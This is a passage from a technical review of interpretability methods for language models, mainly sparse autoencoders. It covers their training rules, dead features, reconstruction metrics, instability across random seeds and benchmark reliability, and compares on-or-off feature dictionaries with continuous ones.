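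Larger models designed to be interpretable mostly don't use on-or-off codes. The prototype models of Ley and colleagues have up to 1.6 billion parameters and score within 2.5 percentage points of comparable ordinary models on standard benchmarks. Like codebook features, they select the k most similar vectors by cosine similarity. But each prototype has a continuous strength, the prototypes appear only at the output, and a remainder carries whatever the prototypes don't capture.

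Steerling-8B uses concepts that its developers labeled in advance. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) annotated training text with more than 33,000 concepts and trained Steerling-8B to pass information through them just before its output. Other channels carry information that the concepts leave out. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

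Madsen and colleagues found that, in smaller versions, the concept layer added a small penalty that stayed fixed as scale increased. This is encouraging for interpretable training in general, but the result can't be carried over to codebook features, which restrict the network at every layer and not only at the end. Readable concepts also don't guarantee useful control. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested interventions on Steerling-8B's concepts, along with other methods on an ordinary model, and concluded that these interventions could not correct the models' errors.

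## Sparse autoencoders as dictionaries with continuous strengths

To interpret a large language model, most researchers fit a dictionary to its activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), instead of retraining the model. Like a codebook, an SAE describes each activation with only a few entries, but each entry's strength is continuous.

### How an SAE works

An encoder computes a strength for every feature, and a decoder adds up the feature directions weighted by those strengths:

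s = σ(E a + b),
â = D s + b′.

Here a is the activation, s the list of strengths and â the rebuilt activation. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, usually scaled to length 1. The vectors b and b′ are constant offsets. The encoder first computes E a + b, which gives each feature a score, and σ then sets most of the scores to zero.

The table shows the calculation for the activation (3, 1) with four features. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and the offsets are zero. A real SAE learns its encoder and decoder weights separately.

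| Feature | Direction | Score | ReLU | TopK, k = 2 | TopK, k = 1 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilt activation | | | (2.97, 1.12) | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Squared error | | | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

ReLU, the rule in the first SAEs for language models, only sets negative scores to zero. Feature 3 therefore stays on at 0.12 because its direction happens to overlap slightly with the activation. To suppress such leftovers, training adds a penalty on the strengths, known as the L1 penalty:

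L = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths).

The penalty also shrinks strengths that should be large. If a single feature would fit best at strength 3, training gives it a strength of 3 − λ/2, which is 2.5 when λ is 1.

TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and leaves scores above it unchanged. Its loss penalizes the number of active features (L0) instead of their strengths. That number changes in jumps, so training the thresholds requires a form of the straight-through estimator. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gemma Scope 2* that TopK and JumpReLU make it easier to separate deciding which features are active from estimating their strengths.

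The first of these is the discrete part of an SAE. With 65,536 features and k = 50, there is an enormous but finite number of possible combinations. The strengths are continuous. The activations (3, 1) and (6, 2) turn on the same two features in the example, at strengths 3 and 1 in one case and 6 and 2 in the other, so a list of active features can't tell them apart. (SAEs with on-or-off features, the subject of the next section, drop the strengths.)

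### Dead features

SAEs can have dead features for much the same reason that codebooks have dead codes. A feature that is never among the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient and can't improve.

A common remedy, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, is an auxiliary loss that gives dead features a separate task. It takes the part of the activation that the SAE missed, e = a − â, and has the highest-scoring dead features rebuild it. If their attempt is ê, the full loss becomes

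L = ‖a − â‖² + α‖e − ê‖².

In the example with k = 1, the missed part is (0, 1). If feature 3 were dead, the auxiliary loss would raise its strength and turn its direction toward (0, 1), and it might eventually score high enough to be selected normally. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's report on its own SAEs, sets α to 1/32 and states that almost all of them had a negligible number of dead features after training. Unlike moving a dead code to a random activation, the auxiliary loss directs unused features toward whatever the dictionary represents badly.

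### From small models to public collections

SAEs are older than large language models, and early ones found edges and similar patterns in images. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied them to small language models, using ReLU and the L1 penalty. The features had short descriptions such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers". A year later, researchers scaled the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a direction in Claude for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the chatbot bring up the bridge in every answer.

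Training SAEs for every layer of a model is expensive, so outside researchers mostly depend on public collections. Gemma Scope 2 covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. The dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and up to a million at four selected layers of each model. The target number of active features ranges from 10 to 150. The collection also has transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation.

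Qwen-Scope covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with up to 35 billion parameters, but only their residual streams. Its dictionaries have 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. The Qwen team trained them on its own pretraining data, mostly for base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, trained on a public dataset.

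McDougall and colleagues found that larger dictionaries and a larger number of active features improved reconstruction without much effect on interpretability scores. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the prediction loss more than replacing an attention or MLP output did, even though the explained variance was similar.

### How well the public dictionaries reconstruct

Explained variance can be badly misleading for SAEs, as Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show. Many language models produce enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first one. As a result, one direction in the activations can account for nearly all of the variance. An SAE that reproduces this direction gets a high score whatever it does with the rest. If w is the direction's share of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly,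 then

total share unexplained ≈ (1 − w) × share unexplained outside that direction.

When the main direction holds 99 percent of the variance (w = 0.99), an SAE that misses 30 percent of the remaining variance still explains 99.7 percent of the total. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-7B that explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction.

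They also measured the public collections on Wikipedia text. The table gives some of their results for one model from each collection.

| Model and layer | Features | Active per token | Variance explained | Explained outside the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 16,384 | 58 | 94% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 16,384 | 61 | 88% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 89% | 75% |
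| Gemma 3 1B, layer 22 | 16,384 | 62 | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 7 | 65,536 | 50 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 50 | 67% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 100 | 72% | 72% |

The Qwen figures exclude the 0.8 percent of activations with extreme lengths, because the Qwen team also removed such activations from its training data. When they are included, the layer-18 SAE with k = 50 explains 77 percent of the total variance, but its error outside the main direction is more than twenty times the variance there. The SAE evidently can't accurately reconstruct the few activations it wasn't trained on.

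In the middle of Gemma 3 1B, quadrupling the dictionary size raised the variance explained outside the main direction by only two percentage points, leaving about a quarter of the variance unexplained. A larger dictionary alone seems unlikely to close this gap quickly.

### Causal effects and discoveries

The usual argument for SAEs is that their features are easier to describe than neurons. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, consider this the main value of SAEs, because descriptions fit SAE features much more closely than they fit neurons. But if superposition is real, neurons are especially hard to describe, so evidence that SAE features affect what a model does is a stronger argument for SAEs.

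Some of that evidence comes from Qwen models that occasionally switch to the wrong language. The Qwen team found features specific to Chinese whose scores rose over the tokens leading up to an unwanted switch. Subtracting a Chinese feature's direction just before the switch made switching less frequent, while subtracting a feature for an unrelated language had almost no effect. The team then fine-tuned models with an added penalty on these Chinese features.

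| Answers with unwanted text in | Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary fine-tuning | With the feature penalty | Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | With the feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.81% | 0.22% | 0.96% | 0.66% |
| Russian | 0.19% | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.07% |
| Korean | 0.36% | 0.00% | 0.43% | 0.07% |

Other abilities were mostly preserved, although the 8B model lost two points on the knowledge test MMLU in a similar run. The control with an unrelated language makes this convincing evidence that the features influence the choice of language. The practical gain over simpler methods varies. For Chinese in the 8B model, a different penalty without SAE features reached 0.70 percent, nearly as good as the 0.66 percent with them.

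The same report describes a search for features behind endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop. Strengthening these features caused loops, and suppressing them reduced loops. But the features were also active when a model repeated something for a good reason, such as restating the options of a multiple-choice question, so penalizing them might have damaged normal behavior. The team instead used the features to produce looping answers on purpose, as bad examples for reinforcement learning, and repetition fell faster and further than with ordinary training.

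SAEs can also reveal patterns in data. Peng and colleagues describe work that used them to find concepts predicting which headlines attract readers, or which party a speaker in Congress belongs to. They also cite Anthropic's research on how Claude composes poetry, which used a close relative of SAEs. Features for possible rhyme words such as "rabbit" were already active after the first line of a rhyming couplet, which suggests that the model plans ahead. *Qwen-Scope* compares test sets and finds that MATH, a collection of competition problems, activates 63 percent of the features that the simpler GSM8K problems activate, while GSM8K activates 10 percent of the features that MATH activates.

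That comparison uses only the discrete part of the SAE, since it records whether a feature is on and ignores its strength. The Qwen team's detector for toxic text does the same. It selects a few features that are on more often in toxic texts than in clean ones, and flags a text if any of them is on anywhere in it. The detector reached an F1 score above 0.90 on English text.

### Different seeds, different features

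If SAEs found the units a network uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired up the features of the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

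SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42 percent of their 32,768 features for an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, and 30 percent of their 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with ReLU and the L1 penalty shared more features than those with TopK.

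Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. A single SAE therefore misses features that a person would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more reassuring results. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, but most features recurred either almost always or almost never. The average isn't directly comparable with the figures above, because Gerasimov et al. used smaller dictionaries and compared only decoder directions.

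Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random groups of stable and unstable features, and deleting the stable ones did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. This was true even though they deleted four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. Descriptions of unstable features were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" occurred in 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

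They also found that the unstable features of different SAEs cover much the same part of the activation space, even though the individual directions differ. For this part of the dictionary, the reproducible unit may therefore be a group of features rather than a single feature. They built a more stable SAE by pooling features from several SAEs, keeping those that recurred most often and briefly training the result. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

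### Why the most important features can be the least stable

A result from Delisle and Tan seems to contradict this. They ranked features by how much the prediction loss rose when they deleted each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The cause is again the dominant direction. Suppose it is (1, 0) and an activation has a component of 10 along it. One feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 10 reproduces this exactly. So do two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 6.25, because their vertical parts cancel. TopK favors neither solution as long as both fit within k, so training with different seeds can produce different ones. If an analyst deletes the first feature of the pair, the second feature's vertical part is no longer cancelled, leaving (5, −3.75).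 The original activation had no vertical part, and adding one makes the model's predictions worse, so the deleted feature looks important.

An L1 penalty favors the single feature because its total strength is 10 instead of 12.5. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in reconstruction. Their main fix removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

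The two studies are probably compatible. The features that share the dominant direction make up only about 1 percent of a dictionary, so they would rarely decide the outcome when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random groups. But they matter a great deal when researchers select the features ranked most important. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of its 50 top-ranked features. In Pythia 1.4B, this never worked with the ordinary ranking, but it worked in 32 percent of cases once they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction.

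The repair doesn't solve the wider problem. Across whole dictionaries, only 44 to 68 percent of features recurred, with or without it.

### SAEs on random networks

High interpretability scores would be weak evidence if features from a network that has learned nothing scored just as well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions that had its random starting weights, new random weights throughout, or new random weights everywhere except the trained token vectors. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so no word had a consistent representation.

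They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on all these and scored 100 features per SAE by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In small models, however, the trained networks scored higher.

A random network still gives the same word the same starting vector, and much of this regularity survives the random layers. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "the", which is easy to describe and recognize. Heap and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how many tokens each feature responded to. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if they became more abstract. In random networks, features mostly kept responding to only one or a few tokens.

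SAEs find something different in trained networks than in random ones, but the usual scores barely reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues also suggest that SAEs may describe random networks faithfully, given how little such networks do. Either way, a good score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network has learned. To show that, researchers need a causal test or a comparison with a random network.

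### Splitting, absorption and structured errors

Researchers choose the number of features in an SAE, and this choice affects which concepts appear. In feature splitting, several narrower features in a large SAE replace one broad feature from a smaller SAE. This isn't necessarily an error, since "punctuation" and "comma after a date" can both be useful categories, but it means that no particular dictionary size gives the correct list of concepts.

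Absorption is more troublesome. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose the activation for "lion" is u + v, where u stands for the initial letter and v for the animal. An SAE with separate features for u and v needs both to represent "lion", but if the "lion" feature points along u + v, it is enough by itself. Training favors the second solution because it uses fewer active features, so the L feature turns off at "lion". Someone who looks only at examples where the L feature is active will miss the problem, because "lion" is not among them.

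Google's SAEs use the Matryoshka loss, mentioned in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, to counter absorption. This loss puts the features in order and requires both the full list and the first part alone to reconstruct the activation. The early features then have to cover general concepts without help from specialized ones. According to Paulo and Belrose, absorption probably isn't the main reason why SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different features, because longer training should increase absorption but made the learned features more similar.

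Delisle and Tan cite a study by Engels, Smith and Tegmark, which found that much of an SAE's reconstruction error can be linearly predicted from the activation. Random noise wouldn't be predictable, so SAEs systematically leave out some of what the activations contain. Some of what they leave out may not consist of separate directions. McDougall and colleagues still list finding truly nonlinear features, and measuring how much the missing ones matter, as open problems.

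### Simple probes and the case for discovery

If SAE features correspond to concepts, they should help detect them. The standard alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations with labeled examples. In the largest comparison, which Peng and colleagues summarize, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and another on the features of an SAE for the same model. They also tried small, unbalanced and mislabeled training sets, where a good dictionary ought to help most. The SAE gave no consistent advantage in any of these settings.

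AxBench (2025), a benchmark with 500 concepts, gave a similar result for Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods, including a linear probe and prompting a language model, detected concepts better than SAEs. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than SAEs for steering. After these results, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

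The team nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 that December, with different aims. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes researchers will use it to audit AI agents and to investigate problems such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. McDougall and colleagues write that they are more excited about using SAEs to explain strange behavior than about designing new kinds.

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs along similar lines. In all the tasks where SAEs did badly, the researcher already knew the concept. A probe can learn a known concept from labeled examples, using the whole activation, including whatever the SAE loses. But researchers can't use a probe to find a concept nobody has thought of. An SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts without needing labeled examples, and a researcher can search the list for those that predict an outcome.

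This argument is good for some uses of SAEs. If an SAE suggests that headlines about protest attract readers, one can check this on new headlines without the SAE, so it matters little that another seed might have missed the pattern. The argument is weaker for finding out what a model contains. Someone who audits a model for hidden goals and finds no suspicious feature can't conclude much, because a different seed or a larger dictionary might have revealed one. Peng and colleagues also note that SAEs have started to do better on known concepts, so the negative results may not be final.

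### Unreliable benchmarks

It is hard to tell whether newer SAEs are better than older ones, because several benchmarks are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench by running its tests repeatedly on the same SAE and following SAEs through training. Two of the tests delete features and measure the effect on classifiers. At some settings, both gave worse scores the longer an SAE had trained, which would mean an untrained SAE is best. Chanin recommends against using either test.

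The other tests can distinguish very different SAEs but are less reliable for similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly separated the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine measures, a different variant scored best for each seed. The most reliable test of concepts was a probing test based on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. Researchers often justify a new SAE design with a small improvement over a similar one, which may be due to chance if they trained each design only once.

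### Interpretability scores and steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five selection rules and six levels of sparsity. They took the interpretability scores from SAEBench. To test steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations while the model followed an instruction. Another language model then gave the text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the feature's concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

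Across all pairs of SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability score and steering performance was 0.298. Ties aside, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The correlation fell from 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active features to 0.18 for those with 160, and was no longer positive for those with 520 or more. The public collections use between 10 and 150 active features, so interpretability scores may be more informative for them than the overall correlation suggests.

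Wang and colleagues then looked for features that steer well by strengthening one feature at a time and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Choosing the features with the largest changes raised steering scores by 53 percent on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation between steering score and interpretability fell to about zero.

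## Sparse autoencoders with on-or-off features

An SAE feature can be easy to interpret when it activates strongly and hard to interpret when it activates weakly. Quirke and colleagues sorted one feature's activations by strength in the language model SmolLM2-135M. The strongest 70 percent came from documentation inside Python code, while the weakest 30 percent came from a wider range of text outside code. A description based on the strongest examples would miss the text outside code. To address this, they train SAEs whose features are either on or off. Comparing these with ordinary SAEs is the most direct way to find out what continuous strengths contribute.

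### What weak activations mean

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much harder weak activations are to interpret. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on MLP outputs of the same model. A judge saw five short passages and had to find the one in which a feature was inactive. In the other four, the feature was active at a similar strength. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. When the researchers acted as judges, they succeeded 65 percent of the time over 56 features, and 78 percent of the time for the strongest activations. Accuracy was up to 20 percent higher for the strongest tenth of activations than for the weakest, but it was well above chance even for the weakest.

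In a variation, the feature was active in all five passages, but at a different strength in one of them. If each feature had a single meaning and strength added nothing to it, judges could only guess which passage was different. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a very weak activation among four very strong ones 51 percent of the time. It picked out a strong activation among weak ones only about 13 percent of the time, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't both be on-or-off and have only one meaning. They also found no clear evidence that strength works as a simple scale, since a scale should be equally easy to judge in both directions. Strength evidently carries some information, but this test can't show whether that information is a degree of the feature's meaning or unrelated content.

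### Rounding strengths to 0 or 1

The on-or-off SAE of Quirke and colleagues adds one step to an ordinary TopK SAE:

â = D · B(TopK(E a + b)) + b′,

where B replaces every positive number with 1 and everything else with 0. In the previous section's example, the activation (3, 1) turned on the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) at strengths 3 and 1. Both strengths now become 1, so the result is (1, 1), with a squared error of 4. If the directions may have any length, training can stretch the first to (3, 0) and rebuild (3, 1) exactly. But the activation (6, 2) turns on the same features and also becomes (3, 1), with a squared error of 10. To tell the two apart, the dictionary needs further features. (*Interpretability as Compression* keeps more detail, rounding the strengths of a trained SAE to 8 bits, or 256 levels.)

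Like the codebook lookup, rounding needs a straight-through estimator during training. In the backward pass, the researchers replace the jump from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−x/2)), where x is the feature's score. Its slope is 0.125 at a score of 0 and 0.05 at a score of 4. Without the division by 2, the slopes would be 0.25 and 0.02, so features with high scores would learn much more slowly. The researchers found that dividing by 2 made training more stable.

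They also tried Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and blends the options during training, much like the sampling used for Transformer Programs. Gumbel-Softmax was unstable when combined with TopK, so they replaced TopK with GroupMax, which divides the features into k equal groups and keeps the highest score in each. For the scores 3, 1, 0.12 and −2.6 with k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while GroupMax keeps 3 and 0.12 because 3 and 1 are in the same group. After rounding, the result is close to a sum of codes from k small codebooks, with at most one code from each. The GroupMax version trained reliably and reconstructed activations more accurately.

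### Transcoders and codebook features

Most of the experiments use transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why MLP layers are difficult to analyze with SAEs. An SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so it is hard to trace how the layer computes it. A transcoder replaces the whole layer with a few features. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found that transcoder features are significantly more interpretable than SAE features. They also added a skip connection, which is a linear map W from the layer's input x to its predicted output:

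ŷ = D · TopK(E x + b) + W x + b′.

The skip connection improves reconstruction without lowering interpretability scores. In the on-or-off version, however, the skip term W x is still continuous, so any part of the output that depends linearly on the input can bypass the features. An on-or-off SAE lacks this bypass, so it is a stricter test.

An on-or-off SAE closely resembles the codebook features of Tamkin and colleagues, since both describe an activation as an unweighted sum of k vectors. The main difference is that the SAE describes a frozen model, which can't adapt to the SAE's errors. A codebook also uses the same vectors to select features and to rebuild the activation, whereas an SAE learns separate encoder and decoder weights. Codebooks select by cosine similarity, so doubling an activation's length never changes the selection. An SAE uses dot products plus an offset for each feature.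 Suppose one feature has a dot product of 3 and no offset, and another has a dot product of 2 and an offset of 2. The second scores higher, 4 to 3, but if the activation becomes three times as long, the first scores higher, 9 to 8. On-or-off SAEs can thus express some differences in strength by switching features.

### Better scores, larger errors and dense features

Quirke and colleagues trained on-or-off and continuous transcoders for four layers of SmolLM2-135M, with values of k from 16 to 128 and three random seeds each. They scored 100 features per layer with the detection and fuzzing tests described in the first section. On average, the on-or-off features matched or beat the continuous ones in fuzzing at every layer and every k. But the on-or-off transcoders explained less variance, and substituting them into the model raised its prediction loss more.

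The autoencoders with on-or-off features also contained features that were on extremely often, and these tended to have low interpretability scores. In layer 9, the most frequent one was on for more than half of all tokens, and the researchers could find no meaning in it. No continuous feature in that layer was on for more than 10 percent of tokens.

Dense features hardly affect a simple average, but they matter a great deal when features count in proportion to how often they are on. Take a sample of 100 features, of which 99 are on for 0.1 percent of tokens and score 0.9, while one is on for half of the tokens and scores 0.67. The simple average is 0.90. The weighted average is

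(99 × 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.67) / (99 × 0.001 + 0.5) ≈ 0.71.

The simple average is relevant to someone browsing the dictionary, while the weighted average suits someone who picks a token and asks what each of its active features means. On-or-off features lost their advantage under the weighted average and often scored below the continuous ones.

The example also suggests that weighted scores are noisy. One dense feature accounts for over 80 percent of the weight in that sample, but only a sixty-fourth of all activity in a full dictionary with k = 32, so the result may depend heavily on which dense features the researchers sampled. Detection is also an awkward test for dense features, because long passages in which they never turn on must be rare and unusual.

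In the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, on-or-off features scored higher even with weighting.

| Average F1, SmolLM2-1.7B | On-or-off | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, simple | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, simple | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

This comparison rests on one training run per type. The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, was also Signum for the large model's dictionaries but Adam for most of the small model's. The reversal could be due to model size, the optimizer or chance.

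High scores can also be misleading. One on-or-off feature with perfect scores was described as "the verb 'search' or its variants", yet it stayed off at several words that fit, and rounding doesn't explain why. The test didn't detect these misses because the passages it used as inactive examples were random and rarely mentioned searching.

### Detecting known concepts

Sparse probing, a test from *SAEBench*, measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from a few features. The table gives the results for SmolLM2-135M with k = 32, in percent and averaged over three seeds. Fine-tuning here means training the transcoder further so that the model's predictions stay close to the originals when the transcoder replaces the MLP layer.

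| Layer | Continuous | On-or-off | GroupMax | Continuous, fine-tuned | On-or-off, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

On-or-off features did better than continuous features at three of the four layers, with or without fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues write that on-or-off features did worse before fine-tuning, but their figures support this only for layer 0. The GroupMax version did at least as well as continuous features everywhere. The differences at layers 18 and 27 are only a few points, and the standard error for on-or-off features at layer 9 is 3.5 points. Still, a dictionary that reconstructs activations less accurately can evidently make some concepts easier to find.

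### Is the unreadable information only displaced?

Quirke and colleagues suspect that rounding moves unreadable information elsewhere instead of removing it. A continuous dictionary can store such information in the weak activations of otherwise readable features. An on-or-off dictionary has no weak activations, but training still rewards accurate reconstruction, so the information moves into new features that are on much of the time. If they are right, it may be impossible to eliminate polysemanticity from neural activations, and trying to decompose them fully into readable parts would be misguided. They say they cannot prove this. They don't recommend on-or-off features for most purposes.

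The argument is plausible, but they did not test whether the dense features carry the same information as the weak activations. One could test this by setting the weak activations of a continuous transcoder to zero and checking whether the dense on-or-off features supply what its output loses.

Dense features can also arise when on-or-off features encode a quantity in binary. Suppose a network stores a whole number from 0 to 7 along a direction v. Three features with the directions 4v, 2v and v can express every value. The feature with direction v is on for 1, 3, 5 and 7, or half the time if all values are equally common. Someone who reads the passages where it is on will find no pattern, although the quantity itself has a clear meaning.

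Networks do seem to store quantities that matter at almost every token. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features, which are on for more than 10 percent of tokens, in ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of these features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. It had far fewer dense features than an SAE trained after they removed the same number of other features' directions. Dense features therefore reflect something in the model rather than just being a by-product of SAE training. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others promote words that begin with a particular letter. Some affect how uncertain the model's predictions are, a role that is hard to guess from the text where they are active.

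A low interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a dense feature is meaningless. However, Sun and colleagues studied the residual stream, and the continuous MLP transcoder in layer 9 had no dense features. Rounding created dense features there, perhaps because on-or-off features are a clumsy way to express quantities such as position.

Training difficulties may contribute too. On-or-off SAEs trained with Adam left nearly all features unused, so Quirke and colleagues used Signum instead. Adam adjusts the size of each weight's steps to its recent gradients, while Signum uses only the sign of an averaged gradient. Some of their dictionaries also had many dead features. The better reconstruction with GroupMax suggests that part of the gap to continuous dictionaries comes from the training method. It would be useful to know whether better training also reduces the number of dense features.

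The choice of k is another possible cause. A token may need fewer than k features. A continuous dictionary can give the extra ones strengths near zero, but an on-or-off dictionary must add each one in full or push its score below zero. It could use features that do little harm on most tokens to make up the number. The scores follow a similar pattern from k = 16 to k = 128, so a single bad choice of k is an unlikely explanation, but fixing k for all tokens could still have an effect.

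### When mixed features are the better solution

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) uses a simplified model to show that a limit on active features can also favor polysemantic features directly. For example, two concepts u and v might have perpendicular directions of length 1, with both present in half of the activations, only u in a quarter and only v in a quarter. If an SAE has two features and only one may be active at a time, using one feature for each concept misses a concept whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.5. Features for u + v and for u alone fail only when v occurs alone, for an error of 0.25. If both features may be active at once, separate features for u and v reconstruct every activation, with 1.5 features active on average.

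Mencattini and colleagues prove that requiring purer features can never improve the best achievable combination of error and number of active features. This supports the general idea that making features more readable may make something else worse. It doesn't support the stronger claim that polysemanticity can't be eliminated, because in their model a dictionary can avoid it with more active features or larger errors. The concepts in the model are also either present or absent, so it can't explain what happens to weak activations.

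They also use the theory to question common interpretability scores. Allowing more active features or larger errors should make purer features possible. Among TopK SAEs for Gemma, auto-interpretability scores went against this expectation in 89 percent of the pairs they could compare, and sparse-probing scores did in 35 percent. A random score would do so in 50 percent. At face value, this is a reason to trust the probing results more, and on-or-off features did well on those. But the theory describes the purest SAE possible within given limits, and ordinary training doesn't aim for purity, so even a good score might fail this check.

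### The Binary Autoencoder

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, don't fix the number of active features. A feature is on whenever its score is at least zero, and the backward pass again uses the slope of a sigmoid. To keep the description simple, they add two penalties to the reconstruction loss, computed over batches of 512 activations:

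L = average of ‖a − â‖ + α × (−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) + β × Σ |cov(i, j)|.

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the batch in which feature i is on, and cov(i, j) is the covariance of two different features, which measures how much they tend to turn on and off together. The weights α and β are both 10⁻⁷. The middle term is an entropy penalty meant to make features turn on rarely.

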